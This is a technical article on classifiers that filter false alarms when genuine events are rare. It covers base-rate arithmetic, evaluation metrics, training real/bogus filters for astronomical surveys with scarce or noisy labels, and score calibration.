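# Learned classifiers for filtering false alarms when genuine events are rare

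## Why an accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms

A false-alarm filter is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that checks a detector's alarms and discards most of them. Astronomers use such filters when searching for supernovae, and security teams use them to find network intrusions. Similar methods are used in medical monitoring and in detecting misuse of AI models. Because the events sought in all these fields are rare, a detector can classify almost every item correctly and still raise alarms that are nearly all false.

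### The pipeline

A sensitive detector scans the incoming data and flags anything that might matter as a candidate. The filter scores each candidate and discards those below a threshold (a later section covers how to choose it). The rest go to a human reviewer or trigger an automatic action, such as a follow-up observation or an account suspension. Nobody normally reviews the discarded candidates, so a genuine event among them usually goes unnoticed.

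The Mini-SiTian array consists of three 30 cm telescopes that prepare the way for a larger Chinese sky survey. *The Mini-SiTian Array* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one program subtracts the unchanging background from each image and a second picks out the remaining sources of light. Most of these are artefacts of misaligned images, bright stars or the instrument itself. The array produces hundreds of thousands of candidates a night, about 99% of them false. Astronomers used to screen them by hand, but an ensemble of neural networks now filters them in real time.

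### Error rates and Bayes' theorem

Recall, which astronomers call completeness, is the share of genuine events that the filter keeps, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of spurious candidates that the filter keeps. Neither rate depends on how common genuine events are, because each is calculated within a single class. Reviewers see a mixture of the two classes, so what matters to them is precision, the share of kept candidates that are genuine. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of genuine events among all the candidates the filter judges.

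The phrase "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected definitions from intrusion-detection papers and found the phrase used for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are false, and even the miss rate. A "1% false-alarm rate" might therefore mean that one alarm in a hundred is false, or that a million harmless items produce 10,000 false alarms.

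Precision follows from the other quantities by counting. Among N candidates, N × base rate are genuine, and the filter keeps a share of them equal to its recall. The remaining N × (1 − base rate) are spurious, and the filter keeps a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Dividing the genuine candidates kept by all the candidates kept, N cancels, which leaves Bayes' theorem:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

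Suppose a detector raises 1,000,000 candidates a day, of which 100 are genuine, a base rate of 0.01%. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate keeps 95 genuine events and about 10,000 of the 999,900 spurious candidates. Precision is about 0.9%, so a reviewer must open more than a hundred alarms, on average, to find one genuine event. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and recall stays the same, the filter keeps 95 genuine events and about 100 false ones, and precision rises to about 49%.

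By the same theorem, the ratio of genuine to false candidates among those kept equals the ratio among all candidates multiplied by recall / false-positive rate. Here the starting ratio is 1 to 9,999, so the multiplier has to reach about 10,000 before half the alarms are genuine. Raising recall from 95% to its maximum of 100% increases the multiplier by only about 5%, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from a lower false-positive rate.

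### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to computer security. The fallacy is the common habit of ignoring the base rate when judging a probability. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

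For the security case, Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. A single security officer, who probably had other duties, would answer the alarms. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he supposed that this officer might tolerate about half the alarms being false, and he thought even that was generous.

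A detector that caught every intrusion would then need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real (the 1999 text misprints this as 0.66%). Lowering recall to 70% at the same false-positive rate reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day against two real ones, which reduces precision to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognize intrusions, limits intrusion detection.

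Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever departs from normal behaviour, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to the requirement, as did a statistical model that another group had tested on system calls. The DARPA result should carry somewhat less weight because the evaluators used simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic had varied too little between training and testing to trigger false alarms.

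The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on guesses. Nobody had measured how often intrusions occurred, and the estimate of the officer's tolerance for false alarms came from studies of operators in power stations and mills. If intrusions were a hundred times more common, or each left traces in a hundred times more records, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would be low enough. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had proved the requirement impossible to meet. Even if his guesses were wrong, the tolerable false-positive rate would still fall in proportion to the base rate.

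Two decades later, Erbacher found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates near 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. For a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, he assumed that 0.37% of packets would trigger false alarms. That would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy about 37,000 analysts on every shift if each handled 12 an hour. The estimate treats each packet as a separate alarm, which surely overstates the work, since one piece of software can set off the same alarm thousands of times. Erbacher wanted more research on removing such duplicates.

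### Accuracy and the area under the curve

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless at these base rates. The table compares the number of wrong decisions in the running example with the number made by a filter that discards everything.

| Filter | Genuine events kept | False alarms kept | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 95 | 9,999 | 10,004 | 99.0% |
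| 95% recall, 0.01% false-positive rate | 95 | about 100 | about 105 | 99.99% |
| Discards every candidate | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99.99% |

The filter that finds nothing has slightly higher accuracy. Because genuine events are rare, the discarded candidates also seem to contain almost none of them. Axelsson noted that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector's recall, and saw no cause for concern. But a filter that discarded all 100 genuine events would still be correct on 99.99% of its discards, so that figure is not evidence of good recall.

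The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve can also mislead, but more subtly. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) express the area as one minus the mean false-positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each genuine event in turn. In the running example, an area of 0.99 means that about 10,000 spurious candidates outrank a genuine event on average.

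Because the area is an average, two very different filters could also have the same area of 0.99. One might rank 1% of spurious candidates above every genuine event, so that keeping even one genuine event means keeping about 10,000 false ones. Another might rank 90 of the 100 genuine events above every spurious candidate, with 10% of spurious candidates outranking the other ten. This second filter can keep those 90 genuine events with no false alarms.

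Shi and colleagues compared thirteen networks on one test set at Mini-SiTian. Two of them had nearly equal areas under the ROC curve, 0.9948 and 0.9932. At the thresholds in use, the first had a precision of 84% with 92% recall, and the second had a precision of 22% with 99% recall. Different thresholds might close much of that gap, but no one could have predicted it from the areas. The area also stays the same when genuine events become rarer, but precision falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, gives approximate precisions of 70%, 25% and 10% for a tool with an area of 0.70 at base rates of 50%, 10% and 3%.

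Many researchers therefore prefer a plot of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots give readers too favourable an impression when genuine cases are few. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that this misreads the difference between the two plots. McDermott and colleagues prove that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally the better measure for rare classes. This area gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring items, which suits a team that can review only the top of the list. However, it can also favour improvements in groups where genuine cases are more common.

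Much of this dispute concerns how to rank competing models. An operator deciding whether a particular filter is usable on a particular stream needs its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and the base rate. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on the early detection of cancerous change in the oesophagus, likewise holds that neither area by itself reflects the burden of false alarms in a clinic.

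### Precision on a balanced test set

Precision is the right measure, but a reported precision can mislead as badly as accuracy when genuine events are much more common in the test set than in the live stream. On a test set of 1,000 genuine and 1,000 spurious candidates, the weaker filter of the running example keeps 950 genuine candidates and 10 spurious ones, a precision of 99%. On the live stream, its precision is 0.9%. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) explains that such test sets arise because researchers keep every example of the rare class that they can find but only a sample of the common one.

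A service that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean surface, had this problem in operation. Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report in *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* that the service's classifier had a precision of 0.794 on balanced data but 0.192 among images that experts had checked, with the same threshold and nearly the same recall. Bayes' theorem predicts most of this drop. The balanced figures imply a false-positive rate of about 25%, which gives a precision of about 0.17 at the service's estimated base rate of one image in twenty.

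*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) reports a similar result for models that detect malicious commands abusing legitimate system programs. After the data was artificially balanced, the models averaged above 99% precision in testing. On a live stream of commands, they produced far more false alarms than expected, though the paper gives no count.

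Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend estimating recall and the false-positive rate from whatever data measure them best, then computing precision for the live base rate, so the test set doesn't have to be rebuilt to match the live stream. However, measuring a very small false-positive rate takes a great many spurious examples. If a filter keeps none of 10,000 spurious test candidates, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03%. In the running example, that rate would mean 300 false alarms a day and a precision of 24%.

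The correction also assumes that the spurious candidates in the test resemble those in live data. Shi and colleagues removed 11,317 of their roughly 190,000 spurious examples because a preliminary classifier had scored them above 0.9. Many of these looked almost identical to real sources, so the test left out some of the hardest cases. A later check on 5,000 operational samples still gave a false-positive rate of only 0.18%, which is encouraging but based on only about nine false positives.

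### Loosening the detector and adding a filter

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more genuine events. When Pinelo and colleagues raised their classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, false positives fell from 26,472 to 6,193 and precision rose from 0.192 to 0.464, but recall fell from 0.963 to 0.818. Improving this tradeoff, rather than choosing a different point on it, requires a classifier that better distinguishes genuine items from spurious ones.

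A filter can provide that discrimination if it has evidence that the detector did not use. A detector might use only brightness, while the filter uses the shape of the surrounding image. The operator can then set the detector's threshold low enough to catch faint genuine events and rely on the filter to remove most of the extra false alarms. The filter should be compared with a higher detector threshold that passes on the same number of candidates. The better filter in the running example passes on about 195 candidates a day, 95 of them genuine. Raising the detector's threshold alone does as well only if the detector's 195 highest-scoring candidates include 95 genuine events.

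Loosening the detector further brings diminishing returns. Suppose a still looser detector raises 2,000,000 candidates a day and the additional million contain only 10 genuine events. The better filter keeps nine or ten of those along with another 100 false alarms, and overall precision drops from 49% to about 34%. The weaker filter lets through 10,000 more false alarms for the same gain. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed event does. The internal-wave service can tolerate misses because the satellite returns to the same places every 12 days, but detecting an intruder later can't undo the copying of a database.

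A filter cannot recover events that the detector missed. If the detector flags 80% of genuine events and the filter keeps 95% of those, the system finds 76%. A filter also doesn't help if it only rescales the detector's score, because the ranking of candidates stays the same. Precision at any given recall is therefore unchanged, and the filter has the same effect as raising the detector's threshold.

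Most real filters rely partly on the same evidence as the detector, so the two can make some of the same mistakes. If a detector flags 1% of harmless traffic and a filter passes 1% of harmless items, together they let through 0.01%, provided their mistakes are independent. But the filter receives only the harmless items that the detector wrongly flagged, and it may well pass many of these too. If it passes half of them, the combined rate is 0.5%, fifty times as high. A filter's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic is therefore not a reliable substitute for its rate on the items the detector flags.

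In principle, a single classifier with access to all the evidence could perform as well as the detector and filter combined. A separate filter is useful when the additional evidence is impractical to gather for every item, or when people have labelled only the candidates the detector flagged.

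## Training a filter when genuine events are scarce

A filter needs labelled examples of both classes. Spurious candidates are easy to collect because nearly every candidate is spurious, but genuine events rarely appear in a random sample. In the running example, 100 of the day's 1,000,000 candidates are genuine, so labelling 10,000 random candidates would yield about one genuine event on average. Collecting 5,000 genuine examples this way would mean labelling about 50 million candidates.

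Developers therefore look for genuine examples where they are more common, or make artificial ones. Every method mislabels some candidates or leaves out some kinds of event, and the filter learns from these faults as readily as from correct labels. Much of the detailed evidence comes from astronomy, where researchers call genuine candidates "real", spurious ones "bogus", and the filter a real/bogus classifier.

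### Matching candidates to a catalogue

Events that somebody has already identified are the easiest to label. A program compares each candidate's position and time with a catalogue and labels the matches as genuine. This works well for asteroids, whose positions astronomers can predict. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF) is a survey that photographs the northern sky from Palomar Observatory in California. Duev, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *Real-bogus classification for the Zwicky Transient Facility using deep learning*, collected 21,641 of its detections of known Solar System objects from one month.

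Supernovae are much rarer. Tomo-e Gozen, a Japanese survey that revisits the same sky three or four times a night, produces up to a million candidates nightly. In *Deep-learning Real/Bogus classification for the Tomo-e Gozen transient survey* (2022), Takahashi, Hamasaki and colleagues tested a filter for the survey using an international register of transients, which are objects that appear or brighten temporarily. Their test set covers four months of observations and contains 125 registered objects, detected 363 times in total. These detections are enough for a rough test but far too few to train a large network.

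Catalogue labels probably favour bright events, since other observers are more likely to have found and reported those. Labels can also be wrong because of coincidental matches. Gandhi, Mahabal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly*, used simulated images to develop a filter called RuBR for NASA's Roman space telescope. They labelled a detection as genuine if it lay within two pixels of a simulated transient. Many noise fluctuations met this condition because a transient too faint to see happened to lie nearby. The researchers therefore labelled every match with a transient fainter than magnitude 26 as spurious. This rule also mislabels any genuine detections of transients that faint.

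### Expert and volunteer labels: the case of braai

Experts can label events that no catalogue lists, but their time is limited, so they usually look at candidates that earlier software has rated as promising. Their labels then leave out whatever that software tends to reject.

Duev and colleagues assembled the training set for braai, ZTF's 2019 filter, from such labels. Most of the ready-labelled genuine examples came from a system in which astronomers vet the survey's discoveries and plan further observations. Many of the spurious examples came from the training set of ZTF's first filter, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) that used measurements such as a source's shape. The team labelled further candidates with a web tool and checked contentious ones individually against the survey's archive. The resulting set had just over 30,000 examples, 55% of them genuine.

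For each candidate, braai receives three images, each 63 pixels square: the new exposure, an older reference image of the same patch of sky, and the difference between them. The difference image shows what has changed, and the other two show what was already there, such as a bright star that the software subtracted badly. Braai is a small convolutional neural network, which scans an image for learned patterns. It has four convolutional layers and two more layers that combine the patterns into a score between 0 and 1. The team tried networks with 18 and 50 layers but found no improvement. Training took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

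On 3,271 test examples, braai had a miss rate of 1.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.9% at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.65, both rates were 1.7%. The Solar System detections were a harder test, because a program had selected them by position and they included many faint objects that people find difficult to see. Braai missed fewer than 3% of them at every brightness, while the random forest missed about 5% of the brightest and 40% of the faintest. On 2,820 detections of recent supernovae, none of which had been in its training set, braai recognized 99.5% and the random forest recognized 80%.

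Even at these error rates, precision can be low when few candidates are genuine. Makhlouf, Turpin and colleagues (2022) estimate in *O'TRAIN* that ZTF produces up to 2 million raw candidates on a clear night, of which between 1,000 and 100,000 are probably genuine. If both error rates stayed at 1.7% across 2 million candidates, precision would be about 3% with 1,000 genuine candidates and 75% with 100,000. ZTF keeps every candidate and attaches braai's score to it, and the research groups that use the data choose their own thresholds and add other criteria.

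The same team also asked volunteers to label about 13,000 candidates on Zooniverse, a website where the public can help with research. Up to ten volunteers judged each candidate from the three images. From the first round, the team selected 1,196 candidates as reliably spurious because fewer than 45% of the volunteers had called them real and the random forest had scored them at 0.45 or lower. When the researchers inspected these candidates again, about 30% proved to be genuine.

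Most of the mislabelled candidates were variable stars photographed in difficult conditions. The volunteers could not have known this because they did not have the light curves, which record each object's brightness over time. More votes on the same three images would probably not have helped. The random forest's measurements came from the same images, so it was not an independent check. The 30% is not the volunteers' general error rate, because the team had chosen most candidates in that round for their ambiguous random-forest scores. Of the 416 candidates selected as reliably real, fewer than 5% were wrong.

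Duev and colleagues corrected the labels and used the set only for testing. Training on the uncorrected labels could have taught braai to discard variable stars in poor conditions, and those discards would have counted as correct in a test with the same labels.

### Injecting artificial events

Injection places artificial events in real data, so developers can produce as many genuine-looking examples as they need and know where each one is. Makhlouf and colleagues used it to train O'TRAIN, a filter meant to work with many different telescopes. Their procedure has five steps:

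1. Measure how the telescope blurs a point of light. The blur varies across the image, so the software measures it separately in a 9 × 9 grid of regions.
2. Add artificial points of light with the same blur, at random positions and over a wide range of brightness, along with suitable noise.
3. Run the ordinary detection software on the altered images.
4. Label candidates at the injected positions as genuine and all others as spurious.
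5. Discard spurious examples at random until the two classes are equal in size.

Running the detector in step 3 matters because the filter will classify only candidates that the detector flags. Injected sources go through the same subtraction as real ones, and any that the detector misses are left out of the training set. Injected sources can also land on top of stars or near the edge of an image, as real ones sometimes do.

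O'TRAIN classified between 93% and 98% of candidates correctly on images from four telescopes. The researchers had simulated most of the genuine examples, however, so the result mainly shows that the network recognizes injected sources. Whether it recognizes real transients equally well depends on how closely the two resemble each other. (Injection can also measure the recall of a finished filter, as a later section explains.)

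Brightness is one way injected sources can differ from a survey's own detections. Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, injected 89,570 sources into images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, and the detector recovered 51,550. Most of the sources it missed were faint, so the injected class contained almost no detections with a signal less than five times the noise, although the survey had many. A network trained on such data could treat faintness as a sign that a candidate is spurious.

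A source's position can similarly mislead a network. If developers inject every source beside a galaxy, the network may learn to rely on the galaxy. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore placed about 10% of their sources without regard to galaxies. For Tomo-e Gozen, Takahashi and colleagues prepared about 600,000 examples around galaxies and the same number at random positions. Developers can vary brightness and position only for the kinds of event they think to simulate. A later section discusses this problem for the Rubin Observatory's filter.

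### Treating the unlabelled stream as spurious

Once injection has supplied the genuine examples, the developer can label every other detection as spurious. This requires no human work, but it mislabels every genuine event in the stream. In the running example, only 100 labels in a million would be wrong. The proportion rises if genuine events are more common or if better image processing has already removed many artefacts. Each wrong label penalizes the network for recognizing a genuine event, so these labels should mainly reduce recall.

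Takahashi and colleagues used this approach to train Tomo-e Gozen's filter on 1.2 million injected sources, labelled genuine, and 2 million actual detections, all labelled spurious. By inspecting samples, they estimated that 0.6% of the spurious labels, or about 12,000, were wrong. About 1% of the genuine labels were also wrong, because some candidates at injected positions were plainly artefacts. The team could not check 3 million images by eye, so they dealt with the errors in two stages.

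In the first stage, the training data was divided into five parts, and each part was classified by a network trained on the other four. Examples whose predicted class disagreed with their label were marked as suspects. These made up about 1% of the data.

In the second stage, the team removed the suspects' labels but kept the images for semi-supervised training, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. The network learned to predict the labels of the labelled examples. It also learned to give nearly the same output when the pixels of any image, labelled or not, changed slightly, which requires no label. The team also tried deleting the suspects, but none of the resulting networks outperformed a simpler network trained on all the original labels. One likely reason is that many suspects were correctly labelled but difficult examples, which are valuable for training.

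The final filter had a false-positive rate of 0.0002 at 90% recall, compared with 0.0099 for the previous one. In operation, it reduced the number of transient candidates from about 5,000 to 40 a night, few enough for people to inspect. The list was also short because the survey accepts a transient only after detecting it twice at the same position. With the new filter, the survey still matched about the same share of registered transients as before, but that comparison covered only five nights and could not measure losses among events that nobody had registered.

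Most of the improvement came from training one network on data from all the sensors, not from the treatment of wrong labels. The previous system had a separate network for each of the camera's 84 sensors. When the team trained a single network of the same simple design on the combined data, the false-positive rate at 90% recall fell from 0.0099 to 0.00033. One of the more complex networks kept all the original labels and had a rate of 0.00016, slightly lower than the final filter's. The difference was roughly ten false positives among about 256,000 spurious test examples, too small to show which was better.

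The two-stage method helps much more when more labels are wrong. At the original error level of about 1%, it reduced the average false-positive rate at 90% recall from 0.0004 to 0.0002. When the researchers deliberately reversed labels until about 10% were wrong, the average was 0.0039 without the method and 0.0003 with it.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested this approach without any human labels in training. They labelled the 51,550 recovered injections as genuine and 43,607 detections from the unaltered survey as spurious. Their method builds on co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples that best fit their labels, and the other network trains on them. Wrongly labelled examples tend to fit badly, so both networks train on fewer of them.

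Ordinary co-teaching discards the worst-fitting examples regardless of class. Here that would remove useful examples, because an injected source that fits badly is probably correctly labelled but faint or unusual. The researchers therefore set separate discard rates, about 5% for the survey class and 1% for the injected class. They also used the miss rate on injected sources to decide when to stop training, because they trusted those labels more.

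To simulate worse contamination, they moved injected sources into the survey class until these made up 15%, 25% or 35% of it. They tested each network on 4,820 detections from 306 objects that people had classified from images and light curves. The table gives the share that each method classified correctly.

| Injected sources in the survey class | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Separate discard rates |
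|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

With ordinary training, 15% contamination reduced recall for supernova-like events from 88.5% to 79.8% and slightly lowered the false-positive rate, as mislabelled genuine events should. Both forms of co-teaching helped, but separate discard rates had a clear advantage only at 35% contamination. Some of the decline down the table may be due to smaller datasets, because the researchers removed examples to keep the classes balanced, leaving the most contaminated set only a third the size of the original. They also set the discard rates to match the contamination they had introduced, whereas a developer working with a new survey would have to estimate it.

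The test objects were unusually clear cases. Each had good detections on at least six nights, and the selection rules left only 342 of more than 3.8 million objects for people to classify. A majority vote over the scores for all of an object's detections classified 304 of the 306 test objects correctly. Applied to all 3.86 million objects, the same rule labelled about 270,000 as transients, most of them seen on only one night. Requiring observations on at least five nights reduced this to 1,770. The method can therefore produce a usable list without human labels, but much of the filtering came from repeated observations, which are not yet available to an astronomer who needs to react on the first night.

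### Class balance and hard negatives

Most of these training sets contain roughly equal numbers of genuine and spurious examples, although the streams do not. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log p for each example, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With 400 spurious examples for each genuine one, a network that ignores the images and gives every candidate a 1/401 probability of being genuine has an average penalty of only 0.017, compared with 0.69 for the best constant score on balanced data. Learning what genuine events look like therefore reduces the penalty very little, and training can settle on a filter that rejects nearly everything.

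Developers can correct this by injecting more events, discarding spurious examples or weighting the penalty. Gandhi and colleagues give the weighted form as

loss = −(1/N) Σ [w₁ y log p + w₀ (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where N is the number of examples, y is 1 for a genuine candidate and 0 for a spurious one, and p is now the network's score, its estimated probability that the candidate is genuine. If w₁ is 400 times w₀, one genuine example counts as much as 400 spurious ones. Weighting and balancing both make the scores too high for a stream in which genuine events are rare, and the next section covers how to correct them.

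Discarding spurious examples can also leave the training set with no examples of a rare kind of artefact. Suppose one kind accounts for 1 in 10,000 candidates in the running example. A random sample of 5,000 spurious candidates has about a 60% chance of containing none of that kind. The live stream would contain about 100 a day, and if the filter passed them all, they would double the better filter's daily false alarms. Weighting avoids this problem because it keeps every example, but training takes longer.

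Deliberately choosing hard negatives, which are spurious candidates that closely resemble genuine events, can be more efficient than choosing spurious examples at random. In *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes*, Pranshu, Misra and colleagues (2026) included about 900 artefacts with a galaxy in the image, so that their network would not classify a candidate as a supernova just because a galaxy was present. Developers can also find hard negatives by running a preliminary filter over the spurious examples and collecting those with high scores.

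If the spurious class comes from an unlabelled stream, however, those high-scoring examples are also the most likely to be mislabelled genuine events. Takahashi and colleagues found that the share of wrong labels rose towards the extreme scores. Giving such examples extra weight could teach the filter to reject the clearest genuine events. Removing them, as Shi and colleagues did at Mini-SiTian, also removes difficult artefacts that the filter could learn from. It is safest to have people check the high-scoring examples, preferably with evidence that the filter lacks, such as a light curve. This takes far less work than labelling the whole stream.

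### Transfer from another telescope or a simulation

A new or small telescope may have too few examples, genuine or false, to train a network from scratch. Developers can instead take a network trained on a larger survey and continue training it on a small local set, a method called transfer learning. The early layers have already learned general features such as edges and points of light, so developers need the local examples only to adjust the network to the new instrument.

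Pranshu and colleagues did this for the International Liquid Mirror Telescope in India, a 4-metre telescope that points straight up and sees only a narrow strip of sky. They had 747 labelled local examples and assembled 12,681 from ZTF, taking most of the genuine ones from a service that classifies the survey's candidates automatically. They reduced the resolution of the Indian images to match ZTF's, trained a network on the ZTF examples, and then continued training it on the local ones with adjustments a hundred times smaller. They tested three networks on images from a different observing season.

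| Training data | Genuine kept, of 269 | Spurious kept, of 334 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTF only | 224 | 6 | 91.5% |
| Local only | 247 | 35 | 90.5% |
| ZTF, then local | 264 | 11 | 97.3% |

The 97.3% came from a fairly lucky run. Over 20 repetitions, transfer learning averaged 95.6%, compared with 91.8% for local data alone, so it does help, but by less than that run suggests. The gain over the unchanged ZTF network came entirely from recall, which rose from 83% to 98%, while false positives rose from 6 to 11. If only one candidate in a thousand were genuine, precision would be about 4% for the ZTF network and 3% for the retrained one. The counts are too small to show which network has better precision, and a higher threshold might well give the retrained network both better precision and better recall.

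Faults in the original labels can also carry over to the transferred network. The researchers preferred ZTF candidates that the automatic service had classified with high confidence, and inspected only a sample of the genuine ones by eye. Preferring confident classifications keeps wrong labels out, but probably also leaves out many difficult events.

Gandhi and colleagues had no examples from the Roman telescope, which had not launched when they built RuBR. They used a large public simulation of the planned survey and injected 100 more transients into each image. The detection software produced nearly 400 spurious candidates for every genuine one. RuBR examines four images of each candidate, including a map of how far each pixel stands out from the noise, along with five measurements from the detection software. Since transients have no preferred orientation, it analyses the images at four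 rotations and averages the results.

On simulated data like its training data, RuBR had 90.1% precision and 71.7% recall. When the researchers retrained braai's network on the same data, it had nearly the same precision but only 51.7% recall. An older network, Deep-HITS, had 85.9% precision and 73.7% recall.

The paper's description of the test set implies that genuine events made up about 5% of it, but the reported accuracy of 99.92% is possible only if the share was about 0.2%, which is close to the share in the detector's actual output. If 5% is correct, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 30% on the detector's output.

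To imitate the move to real data more realistically, the researchers trained a version of RuBR on the injected transients alone and tested it on those in the public simulation, where subtraction left different artefacts. Precision fell from 91% to 36%, and recall from 56% to 54%. They then tried domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled images from the new source. An additional part of the network is trained to identify each example's source, while the rest is trained to prevent this and still separate genuine candidates from spurious ones. On the public simulation, this raised precision to 49% and recall to 72%.

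Those figures use the threshold that gave each version its best balance of precision and recall. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, adaptation raised recall from 54% to 85% but lowered precision from 35% to 27%, so an operator without labelled data to choose a threshold might get a much longer list of false alarms. The listed test set contains only 177 transients from the public simulation. Gandhi and colleagues intend the adapted filter for the start of the mission, with training on Roman's own detections to follow once people have labelled some of them.

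## Calibrating scores and setting the threshold

A filter trained on balanced or weighted data produces scores that are too high to read as probabilities in the live stream. Calibration corrects the scores, and the operator then has to choose a threshold below which alarms are not passed on.

### Correcting for the live base rate

The correction is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a candidate is genuine divided by the probability that it is spurious. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, write the probability of a class in terms of two quantities. One is the base rate, which gives the prior odds: base rate / (1 − base rate). The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often candidates with a given appearance occur among genuine events than among spurious ones. In odds, Bayes' theorem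 just multiplies the two:

training odds = training prior odds × likelihood ratio

live odds = live prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is the same in both lines, dividing one by the other removes it:

live odds = training odds × (live prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a filter trained on balanced data gives a candidate a well-calibrated score of 0.99. The prior odds in training are 1, and a score of 0.99 is equivalent to odds of 99. In the running example the base rate is 1 in 10,000, so the live prior odds are 1/9,999. Multiplying 99 by the live prior odds gives live odds of 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, which is a probability of about 1%. The table shows the same correction for other scores.

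| Score after balanced training | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 100 | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

At low base rates, the useful differences between scores all appear in the last decimal places. A system that rounds scores to two decimals stores the same score for a candidate with a 9% chance of being genuine and one with a 50% chance. Storing the logarithm of the odds avoids this problem.

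The same formula corrects for class weights used in training. If each genuine example had 400 times the weight of a spurious one, the operator multiplies the training prior odds by 400 before applying the formula. The correction, like any rescaling of the scores, does not change precision at a given recall.

The derivation assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions differ. Several of the training methods in the previous section break this assumption. Adding hard negatives gives training a larger share of spurious candidates that resemble genuine events than the stream has, so the corrected probabilities of such candidates are too low. Removing hard negatives, as the Mini-SiTian team did, has the opposite effect. The live base rate is also usually a guess, and if the guess is twice the true value, all the corrected odds are twice what they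 should be. As a simple check, the corrected probabilities of the candidates that reviewers examine should add up to roughly the number they confirm.

### Fitting scores to labelled examples

The base-rate correction works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for the mix of genuine events and false alarms in the training data. Many classifiers' scores are not, so developers usually use a calibration set to fit a function that turns each raw score into a probability.

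Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the raw score s:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a s + b)))

Platt scaling fits a and b by maximizing the probability of the calibration labels. If s is already the log odds, a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all by the same amount. The base-rate correction is the special case where a is 1 and b is the log of the ratio of prior odds. Because it fits only two numbers, Platt scaling works with small calibration sets, but it will be wrong wherever the true relationship doesn't follow the curve.

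Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the calibration examples by score and merges neighbouring groups until the share of genuine examples never falls as the score rises. If four equal groups, in ascending order of score, contain 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% genuine examples, the method merges the middle two and gives both 25%. It can follow any rising shape, but it needs more data and is least reliable at the top of the scale. If the five highest-scoring calibration examples all happen to be genuine, every later candidate with a score that high gets a probability of 100%.

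Developers can enrich the calibration set with genuine events, rather than drawing it at random from the stream, and then apply the base-rate correction. They should keep the calibration set separate from the data used for any later step. In *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, Luo and Zhou (2025) calibrate networks that outline objects in medical images. They fit the calibration function on one set of images and choose their thresholds on another.

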